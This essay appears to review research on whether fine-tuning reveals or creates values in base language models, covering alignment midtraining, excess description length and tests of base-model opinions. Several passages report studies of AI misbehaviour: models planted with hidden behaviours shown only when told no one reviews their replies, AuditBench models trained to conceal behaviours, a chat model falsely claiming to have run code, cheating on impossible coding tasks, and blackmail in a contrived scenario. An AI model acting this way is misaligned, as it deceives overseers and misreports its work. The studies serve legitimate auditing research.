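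Choosing an option is also different from acting, and Tice and colleagues couldn't test how their 6.9-billion-parameter models would act in long tasks with tools because the models couldn't carry them out. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents with a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason by training on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

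On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. The order did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversation, both models trained on documents about AI alignment did at least as well as the one that wasn't, and on a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents scored higher than the one trained on aligned documents. The three models' average scores didn't differ significantly on tasks where a model could secretly break rules or cheat at impossible coding problems.

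OpenAI suggests that the documents may make alignment more salient to a model, regardless of how the AIs in them behave. That would also fit the surprisingly good result for the smaller model trained on misaligned documents throughout. But OpenAI trained its models on about 340 million tokens of documents in a single late stage, so its results don't rule out a stronger effect from documents spread through pretraining.

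Later experiments looked at when such a prior affects what a model learns next. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found a similar effect in models of up to 110 billion parameters, but the effect was easily disrupted.

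The researchers trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were first trained on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. With this change, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter models still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

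These results give some support to the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a finished model's alignment. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. A few clear examples in later training seem to outweigh a great many pretraining documents. The prior should matter most where later training offers few or no examples, as with the power-seeking scenarios, which Tice and colleagues' post-training barely covered.

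Even there, its influence may be limited. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, so a model could learn them only from the documents. The documents raised the largest model's compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

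## Whether light tuning reveals a value or creates one

In the trading experiment, 164 examples mixed with about 8,000 others were enough to change which motive the models acted on. Testers often use more examples than that just to get a base model to answer questions. Suppose a base model gives no usable answers about honesty and tact, but after training on 200 example answers it recommends honesty in 80% of new cases. It may have already leaned toward honesty and only needed to learn how to answer, or it may have learned that preference from the examples.

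A tuned model could behave identically whether tuning revealed a value or created one, so its answers can't show which happened. The amount of training it needed might, because eliciting something a model already has should take less training than instilling something new. Researchers have found ways to measure this for capabilities such as arithmetic, but it is much less clear that the same measurements work for values.

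### The superficial alignment claim

The idea that tuning mostly reveals what pretraining put into a model became popular in 2023. Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a base model on 1,000 examples and got a strong instruction-following model, LIMA. They claimed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment training only teaches it which formats to use with people. Later that year, Lin and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt and no tuning.

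Research on models' internals gave some support to the idea that light tuning reveals what a model already has. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that when a model already had a relevant capability, fine-tuning changed it only minimally. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first thousand examples, which shouldn't happen if tuning only changes the format.

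Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides were using an undefined claim. They replace it with a measurable one. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that level:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

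The program includes whatever someone adds to the model, such as a prompt, training data or extra parameters. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the reported figures are upper limits on its length.

None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% on school mathematics problems by itself. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The smaller program therefore produced most of the improvement, as the 2023 claim would suggest, but the rest required a much larger program, as the critics said.

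This is good evidence about the tasks they measured, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions, but it is not evidence that a chatbot's values come from pretraining, although the word "alignment" can suggest this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write of models being "adapted" to a task, to avoid confusion with AI safety.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to count how much a model absorbs from its training examples. The loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A label with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a label with probability 0.93 costs about 0.1 bits. The tester records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, adds up these losses, and subtracts what the same number of new examples would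 cost the finished model:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

The name comes from a way of sending data. Alice and Bob have identical copies of the model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, using shorter messages for those the model gives a higher probability, and both train their copies on each answer as it arrives. The summed loss is the total length of her messages. Some of that length comes from unpredictability that even the finished model can't remove, and the excess measures what the model has learned that also helps with new questions.

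Take 100 questions with yes-or-no labels and a model that starts by guessing. If its loss is 1 bit on each of the first five examples and 0.1 bits on the other 95, then

EDL = (5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1) − 100 × 0.1 = 14.5 − 10 = 4.5 bits

If the loss instead falls evenly from 1 bit to 0.1 over all 100 examples, it averages 0.55 bits, and

EDL = 100 × 0.55 − 100 × 0.1 = 55 − 10 = 45 bits

Both models end up equally accurate, but one learned ten times as much from its labels. Learning little from the labels suggests that the examples mostly showed the model which of its existing abilities to use. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show it which kind of reply the tester wants.

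Memorised answers don't count toward the total. If coin flips decide the labels, encoding each one takes about 1 bit before training, and encoding each new label with the finished model still takes 1 bit. The excess is therefore about zero, however well the model has memorised the old labels.

Learning the answer format adds to the total number of bits, and for a base model it can outweigh everything else. Suppose the model leans toward neither answer but gives "yes" and "no" a probability of only 0.01 each, because it doesn't expect a one-word answer. Encoding the first label then takes 6.6 bits, 5.6 of them because the model hasn't yet learned that the answer is "yes" or "no". That is more than the 4.5-bit total in the calculation above. The model learns the format quickly, so the number of bits per example starts high and then drops sharply.

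This early drop can also make teaching look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall steadily as the training set grows when tuning elicits a capability, and to rise for a while when tuning teaches a new one. But learning the output format makes it fall at the start in either case. They recommend scoring only the answer or normalising the output. With yes-or-no answers, the tester can divide by the total probability of the two valid words, so that first label takes only 1 bit to encode.

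The measure also depends on the training method. A higher learning rate can change the result on the same data, so the figures are comparable only when the method stays fixed.

### How little it takes to elicit a capability

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained varying numbers of randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest of the model. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered.

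At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits. That is far too little to store a skill such as answering science questions, so almost everything the tuned model uses must already be in the frozen parameters. But "up to half" is the best case, and the result doesn't show how much of the gap was due to format.

*Bits That Count*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, applies excess description length to the same problem. It finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes just a few bits from one example. The results cover several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning.

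Donoway and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which they controlled what the model knew beforehand. They report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication turned a later task from teaching into elicitation, and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced the excess description length to nearly zero. Tuning a small set of parameters started to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit for teaching. Nobody has yet explained why the thresholds lie where they do.

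### What a model can already reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026), a position paper without experiments, defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling and search. In its terms, training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within this set more reliable, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

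They borrow the mathematics of free energy from physics. Training lowers the average "energy" of the model's replies, where good replies have low energy, and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. With energy as the negative of reward, this is the same trade-off that lies behind the log ratios used to compare Gemma and Llama. For two replies a and b with rewards R_a and R_b, it gives

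log (q_a / q_b) = log (p₀_a / p₀_b) + (R_a − R_b)/β

where p₀ is the base model's distribution, q is the trained model's and β sets the penalty.

Suppose a base model gives reply a once in 1,000 attempts and reply b the rest of the time. If the reward advantage of a, divided by β, is 5, training raises its share to only 13%. An advantage of 9 raises it to 89%. A fairly small increase in reward can therefore turn a rare reply into the usual one. This looks like a new ability, although training has only changed how often the model gives each reply.

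Li and Liu distinguish four cases. In a "basin", the model already produces the behaviour reliably. In a "tail", the behaviour appears only after many samples. Behind a "barrier", ordinary sampling almost never produces the behaviour because it requires a series of unlikely steps, as a long proof might. In the fourth case, the base model does not support the behaviour at all, so training needs new information. A tester can tell a tail from a barrier by drawing many samples from the base model and checking whether the behaviour ever appears.

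This check gives almost no information about values. A base model can already write a story in which David betrays Linda and one in which he stays loyal, so training it toward either only changes how likely it is to write each one. Nearly all tuning toward an opinion would therefore count as elicitation, even if the model almost never expressed that opinion before. To find a latent value, the tester has to know how likely the base model was to favor each side before training.

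### Why cheap tuning proves less about values

When half a kilobyte of added information lets a model solve 72% of a set of new mathematics problems, the solutions can't have come from the half-kilobyte. The result is convincing because the problems have right answers that nobody gave the model. Questions about values have no such answers for the model to recover. If the answers in all 200 training examples put freedom above equality, the "correct" answer to every test question does too, because the tester decided that it should.

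A model can then succeed by learning the rule "always favour freedom", which takes very little information. If a model with no leaning learns the rule after five examples, its excess description length is 4.5 bits, as in the calculation above. The same model might learn "always favour equality" in just as few bits. A low excess description length is still evidence that the model already represents the concept of freedom and can identify which option offers more of it, but a model can do both without leaning toward freedom.

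The parameter counts have the same limitation. If changing 100 parameters makes a model favour freedom, most of what it needs to recognise freedom was already there. But the preference may be in those 100 parameters, since a preference between two things the model can already recognise could take up as little as one bit.

### Tuning toward a value and toward its opposite

A fairer test would compare how much tuning it takes to move a model toward a value with how much it takes to move the same model toward the opposite value. This is a proposal, not an established method. The tester would prepare one set of questions, label it once in favour of honesty and once in favour of tact, and train a fresh copy of the base model on each version with identical settings. Both copies have to learn the same format and recognise the same two concepts. If that takes about the same amount of tuning for each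 copy, any difference in the total reflects how readily the model adopts each side.

These invented models each train on 100 examples and end every run with a loss of 0.1 bits. In the first two rows, the loss stays at its starting level for five examples and then drops to 0.1 bits.

| Base model | Cost of tuning toward honesty | Cost of tuning toward tact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 4.5 bits | 4.5 bits | 0 |
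| Gives honesty a probability of 0.8 from the start | 1.1 bits | 11.1 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Starts at 0.5, but learns honesty in 5 examples and tact in 20 | 4.5 bits | 18 bits | 13.5 bits |

The second model doesn't need this test, because its option probabilities already show the leaning. The comparison would be most useful for the third model, which looks indifferent before training and shows a difference only in how fast it learns. A latent value hidden by a format problem could produce this pattern.

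Excess description length can be zero even when tuning fails. Suppose tuning toward tact has no effect on the second model, so its loss stays at 2.3 bits per example throughout. The summed loss over 100 examples is 230 bits, and the finished model's loss on 100 new examples would also total 230 bits. The excess is zero, as if learning tact had required no information. The tester therefore also has to report the summed loss and the final loss.

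A model could also need more training to favour tact than honesty for reasons unrelated to its existing values. Tact may be harder to recognise than honesty, or the tactful answers may use less common words. Running both tunings on two different base models would help, because a rule that is inherently harder should be harder for both. The tester would also need to shuffle the options, repeat the training with the examples in several orders, and include a pair of rules with no obvious moral content, such as favouring towns and favouring villages, to measure how large a difference arises by chance.

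Even a clear result would show only that the base model leans toward a value. Most people who write about honesty praise it, and training on their writing may make honesty easier for a base model to learn. The result would also describe whichever persona the tuning examples implied.

### The nearest experiment so far

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this comparison, although its experiments used chat models and didn't include opposites. The researchers trained models on a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more easily.

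Researchers made five models with known hidden behaviours, such as going along with a user's faulty reasoning or leaving out obvious dangers. Each model behaved this way only when told that nobody would review its replies. Ten methods of provoking the behaviour without that trigger couldn't distinguish these models from control models that never had it. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, each model with a hidden behaviour showed it more than its control did.

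The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that made the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chat model claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues divided the score after training 5% of the parameters by the score after training all of them. The result was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for the other two.

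These differences are large, but the behaviours differ in other ways besides whether the model already had them. One of the five planted behaviours was laziness (doing only part of a list of tasks), and all five models struggled to learn it, including the one that already had it. Some behaviours are hard to learn by tuning only a small share of the parameters, so slow learning doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. The researchers haven't measured how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a behaviour.

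When they trained too many parameters, models without the behaviour learned it too, which closed the gap between them and the models that already had it. Most of their experiments used 200 or 450 training examples. A few hundred examples can therefore instil a behaviour, and a tester who lightly tunes a model by updating all its trainable parameters may not be able to tell whether the tuning has done so.

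Looking inside the tuned model may not show whether tuning revealed a value or created it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. A trace of honesty in the activations would show that the tuning was about honesty, which the tester already knew. Tuning that only elicited an existing leaning might leave the same kind of trace as tuning that created one.

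### Value Drifts

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through training, starting from four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. The questions came from an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, and the researchers rephrased any statements as questions. At many points during training, they sampled five free-text answers to each question. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 judgments and agreed with 92% of them.

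Each base model went through supervised fine-tuning on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and replies. Neither was made to teach opinions. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 with WildChat, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

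The datasets had the same tendencies as the models tuned on them. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples relevant to the test topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. A tester who saw only the Alpaca version might conclude that the base model had latent sympathy for immigration, while one who saw only the WildChat version might conclude that it had none. Both versions started from the same base model, so the difference between them came from the tuning.

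Whether WildChat changed the model's values is less certain. Its replies came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and this is partly a matter of style. A model could learn to give neutral answers more often while keeping the same balance between support and opposition when it takes a side. To separate a change in style from a change in values, a tester would measure the ratio of supporting to opposing answers as well as the share of neutral ones.

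Bhatia and colleagues didn't use light tuning either, since they updated every parameter and went through the data three times. When training on WildChat, they saved checkpoints only every 500 steps, so the results can't show what the first few hundred examples did.

They then applied preference optimisation with two common datasets and three algorithms: PPO, which uses a separate reward model; DPO, which does not; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for some topics but understates the change on others. On one of the datasets, support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, though by only 0.01 with DPO. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected replies usually take much the same stance and differ mostly in style.

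To test this explanation, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supporting replies and others to prefer the opposing ones, which is close to the opposite-value comparison. On immigration, DPO training towards support raised the smaller Llama model's support by 0.53. DPO training towards opposition moved the model only partway, and opposition didn't become its main stance. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction.

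We would expect a model that already leaned toward support to respond unevenly to DPO, as these models did. But they had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the leaning may have come from that stage rather than from pretraining. DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point, which makes a reversal harder. We would learn more about base models by repeating the experiment without the supervised stage and recording how much training the model needed as well as its final stance.

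### A lightly tuned model as a window on its base model

Supervised fine-tuning seems to matter just as much in far larger models. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored similarly to the finished products on a range of safety tests. The researchers limit this finding to Gemini, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining.

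A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, does try to separate them. The researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, each time with replies from a different source. Two traits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, depended largely on the source of the replies. The tuned model had both traits when the replies came from a Gemini model, but not when they were the original replies from Olmo 3's training data.

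By contrast, the source of the replies did not significantly affect how much distress the models expressed after repeated criticism, but the base model did. After training on the same Olmo data, Gemini's base model expressed significantly more distress than Olmo's. This makes distress a better candidate for something that was already in the base model, although the researchers think the prompts in Gemini's usual training data also contribute.

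Their results suggest that removing the examples that touch on a value may not keep a tuning set neutral. About 7% of the prompts had replies that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to these prompts with replies from Olmo's data removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, so other examples evidently carried the trait. In another run, using Gemini's replies for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all from a safety dataset, increased blackmail.

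A single lightly tuned model is poor evidence of its base model's values. A tuning set of 200 replies written by a chatbot may carry that chatbot's leanings, even if none of the replies mentions honesty or tact. A coherence search avoids outside opinions by taking its labels from the base model, but it can turn a slight tilt in that model into a uniform set of answers, which the tuned model then learns.

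Comparing several tuned models can help the tester judge whether a leaning comes from the tuning or the base model. If the leaning changes when the tuning replies come from a different source, it probably comes from the tuning. If it stays the same across several sources but differs between two base models with identical tuning, it probably comes from the base models. The gap between Gemma and Llama, for example, lasted through training on the same preference data. Some dispositions that researchers planted during pretraining also survived later training. For the model that recommends honesty in 80% of cases, the most useful next step would be to tune a fresh copy on the same 200 questions with the answers reversed. If that copy recommends tact just as often and learned to do so just as quickly, the original 80% is no evidence that the base model favoured honesty.

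## What a failure to find a value shows

Two tests of base models seem to contradict each other. *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reported that purely pretrained models show no significant value orientation. But Christian and colleagues compared word probabilities in two pretrained models and found that, as answers to what is best, Llama ranked words about individual goals higher and Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

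Both reports can be right, because a test can miss a value that a model has, and the 2024 test could have done so in several ways.

### The ValueLex test

To decide which values their ValueLex method should measure, Biedma and colleagues asked more than 30 models for words describing their own values. They grouped the words by meaning and by how often they occurred together, and arrived at three broad values: competence, character and integrity.

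They then gave the models a sentence-completion test. Psychologists use such tests on the theory that people reveal their concerns when they finish an ambiguous sentence. The researchers adapted 50 openings from a test published in 1950, including "I regret...", "My greatest worry is..." and "Other LLMs...". GPT-4 scored each completion against each value from 0 (conflicts with it) to 6 (supports it), with 3 as neutral. Its scores agreed well with human scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The base models' average scores were neutral.

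A score of 3 can mean that a completion is balanced, or that it has nothing to do with the value. One Llama 2 base model continued "I..." with a question about upgrading 16 gigabytes of computer memory, which has nothing to do with integrity. Suppose 90% of a base model's completions were irrelevant and scored 3, while the other 10% scored 5. The average would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, which looks neutral even though every relevant completion supports the value. A chatbot with the same leaning would average 5 if it always stayed on the subject.

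The choice of values also put base models at a disadvantage. Most of the models that supplied the words were tuned, and the resulting values include helping users and behaving professionally. A base model that often writes about family or faith is unlikely to score highly on these. Some openings also presuppose an AI speaker, but a base model might continue "My data..." as a complaint about a phone contract.

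The same study got a different result when it had models list their values. A Llama base model produced family, happiness, work, money, health and faith, among others. Base models gave 564 different words, compared with 197 from aligned models, and the words fell into four groups close to those in Schwartz's theory of human values. This is weak evidence that base models hold those values, since text like "List your values" probably comes from a worksheet for people, and the model may be predicting how a person would fill it in. But the lists do show that the neutral scores depended on the readout.

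Christian and colleagues' result is compatible with those neutral scores, because two models could both write mostly irrelevant completions and still rank "freedom" and "love" differently.

### Base models near the political centre

Rozado (2024) had the same difficulty with political questionnaires in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. Rozado gave 11 of them to 24 chatbots and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most of the questionnaires placed the chatbots left of centre. They placed the base models very close to the centre, which is also where random answers landed.

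On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, even though Rozado added phrases such as "I select the answer:" to the prompts and retried invalid answers up to ten times. GPT-3.5 matched each response to one of the permitted answers. It agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time on a sample of chatbot responses, but only 56% of the time for base models (a kappa of 0.41). If the errors were spread evenly over the options, they would shrink a real leaning to roughly two-fifths of its size in the final score.

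Rozado rightly calls the base-model results inconclusive, because the chatbots' leanings may have come from pretraining and become visible only after tuning.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three measures that don't require a model to pick an option. The models wrote policy recommendations and comments on 290 public figures. Rozado checked whether the text used phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress, and had GPT-4o mini judge the politics of the recommendations and the warmth of the comments. Base models again scored near the centre on questionnaires, but they leaned mildly left on all three new measures.

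Incoherent text could explain the disagreement, as Rozado suggests, because it adds noise to any measurement. But noise alone would weaken a leaning rather than push three measures in the same direction, which bias in the measures could do. Rozado notes that phrases favoured by Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than ones favoured by Republicans, such as "balanced budget". The other two measures share a judge, which may itself be biased. The mild left lean is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the questionnaire scores near the centre are very weak evidence against it.

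### Seven explanations for a null result

A test can find no leaning for at least seven reasons, and only one of them is that the model has none.

| Why the test found nothing | Check that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The answers were unusable | Report the share of usable answers, then try a prompt or readout that raises it |
| Format bias hid the content | Compute adjusted responses, and reword questions so that "yes" supports the other side |
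| The answers were flat | Ask factual questions in the same format; if those answers are flat too, the readout has failed |
| Opposing personas cancelled out | Have the model answer many questions in one document and see whether its answers go together |
| The value needs a context the test didn't supply | Vary the situation, the genre and the stakes |
| There were too few samples | Calculate the smallest leaning the test would probably detect |
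| The model lacks the value | Rule out the other six, using a test that finds the value in models known to have it |

Several of these can produce the same final score. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put 48 real Swiss referendums to nine leading chatbots. Two of them voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. On a left-right scale, these votes largely cancel out and make the chatbots look centrist. The paper interprets the votes as aversion to change, which would be a value, but not the one this scale measures. But a habit of answering "no" would produce the same votes. Rewording each proposal so that "yes" kept the existing law would distinguish the two explanations.

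A central score can also come from a mixture of strong views. Rozado distinguishes a test-taker with moderate opinions on everything from one whose left-wing and right-wing opinions cancel out, and thinks the base models in the 2024 study were the second kind. But random answers cancel out too. Rozado asked every question in a fresh prompt, so a base model could answer one as a socialist and the next as a libertarian, and this would look the same as guessing in the results.

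A tester could have the model fill in the whole questionnaire many times, each time in a single document. If the answers within each document favor one political side, but that side varies between documents, the personas are cancelling out. The model has no overall tilt under those prompts, even though most of the characters it writes have firm opinions. If the answers within a document are unrelated, the model is probably not responding to the politics of the questions.

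Missing context is the hardest explanation to exclude, because researchers cannot test every context in which a value might appear. Kane and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in models, and the models showed these behaviours only when told that nobody would review their replies. A base model's leaning toward loyalty might similarly appear in stories about rivals but never in a survey.

### From a null result to a probability

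How much a null result should change someone's mind depends on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a value that is present. It also depends on the false-positive rate, the probability that it reports a value that is absent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the value is present after a null result are

odds before the test × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose the prior probability that the value is present is 50%, and the test's false-positive rate is 5%. If the test's sensitivity is 30%, the odds that the value is present after a null result are 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74, so the probability falls only to 42%. If the sensitivity is 95%, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, and the probability falls to 5%.

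| Sensitivity | Probability after a null result, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 75% |
| 58% | 31% | 64% |
| 87% | 12% | 35% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% |

The right-hand column applies to a value that nearly all writers share, such as preferring not to be hurt. Someone with good reason to expect a base model to lean that way should still think it probably does after a weak test finds no sign of it.

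Repeating a weak test helps only if each repetition could find what the others missed. If two independent tests with 30% sensitivity both find nothing, the probability that the model has the value falls from 50% to 35%. But if both tests use the same readout and it can't detect the value, the second null result adds no evidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests that look for harmful output. If one model produces harm in 1% of its answers and another in 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. A null result on the same number of prompts can therefore be strong evidence about common behaviour but almost worthless for rare behaviour.

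A test that finds no cases of a behaviour still limits how common the behaviour can be. If it occurs at rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. A tester who sees no betrayals in 300 stories can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

This limit holds only for the kind of prompt the tester sampled, and only if the samples are independent. A tester who draws 100 stories from each of three prompts has 300 stories but only three prompts. The rate of betrayal on those three prompts is probably low, but the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of similar prompts that lead to betrayal is still 63%.

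The 3/n limit applies to events, such as a threat or a betrayal. Most value tests instead look for a tilt in answers that go both ways, and a small tilt takes far more data to detect. A tester needs about 780 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55/45 split with the usual 5% significance test. With 100 answers, the chance is about 17%. Reading the option probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling, but the results will still vary between prompts.

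### Finding out how sensitive a test is

Testers estimate a test's sensitivity with positive controls, which are models known to have the value. They run the test on these models and count how often it finds the value.

The largest set of such controls, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), is for finding hidden behaviours in chatbots. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring a country. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

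At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% of runs with the best tool. That tool dropped the chat layout and had the model continue plain text, as a base model does, from varied openings written by another model. Plain text continuation without the varied openings did no better than chat, so most of the gain came from the variety of prompts.

Results varied widely around these averages. For some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Results also varied by behaviour. Ordinary chat exposed a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When the agent could also read transcripts from an automated auditing program, the figures were 37 and 41. A test therefore has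 no single sensitivity, and a control that shows it can detect one value may be little evidence that it can detect another. These percentages also don't carry over to base models, because base models have no training in concealment.

Sometimes a control shows that a test isn't working. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether removing directions from small Pythia models changed their output as expected. In the models with 160 million parameters, the test detected 90% of the positive-control directions. In those with 410 million, removing the control directions often had the wrong effect, so a failure to find anything else in them would not have been evidence of its absence.

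A test can also pass its controls and still be too weak to detect the effect it is looking for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, looked for an effect in individual people and found none, although it did detect known effects. A calculation done afterwards showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The study recommends calculating the number of trials needed from the variation in the actual measurements, because a calculation from a textbook effect size can be wrong by a factor of ten.

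Planted values may also be much easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues gave an agent information about how narrow fine-tuning had changed the activations of 33 models. The agent identified the broad subject of the tuning for 91% of them, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only question the models. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. The researchers describe the signals from narrow tuning as artificially strong. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the tuning data, the agent's average grade fell to a failing one.

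A leaning from pretraining comes from billions of varied documents, so it probably resembles the diluted case more than the narrow one. The authority-word control that Christian and colleagues used is relatively easy to detect, so a test that passes such a control might still miss a natural leaning of the same kind.

Testers could make controls more realistic by planting a value at several strengths, such as in models that favour honesty 55%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. They could then report the weakest leaning the test reliably detects. They could also mix the examples that teach the value into a large amount of ordinary text, or plant the value during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with the behaviour of AI characters.

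### Values a model represents but does not use

A value might be represented inside a model even when tests of the model's output don't find it. Xu's October 2026 study is the clearest example in base models, although it concerns rhetoric, not values. Every base model contained the direction for explaining things by analogy, but adding that direction steered only some of the models.

Xu sorts the models into three tiers. The direction has no effect in "true" base models such as Gemma 2, works partly in "pre-wired" base models such as Qwen 2.5, and works fully in instruction-tuned models. The Llama 3.1 base model falls between the first two tiers.

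Xu also measured how much adding the direction changed the models' next-token predictions. The change was at most 0.018 in the Gemma base models, but reached 0.086 to 0.100 in the tuned versions. This suggests that the direction hardly affects the base models' output. Xu's discussion instead describes the change in Gemma as large and says that it produced noise, which would be a different failure and fits the measurements less well.

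The steering scores support the tiers much better than the similarities between analogy directions do. At the most favourable pair of layers, the directions in Qwen's base and tuned versions had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma but only 0.30 for Llama, which the tiers place between Qwen and Gemma. When Xu compared both versions at the same layer, Gemma's similarities (0.31 to 0.55) were mostly higher than Qwen's (0.17 to 0.46).

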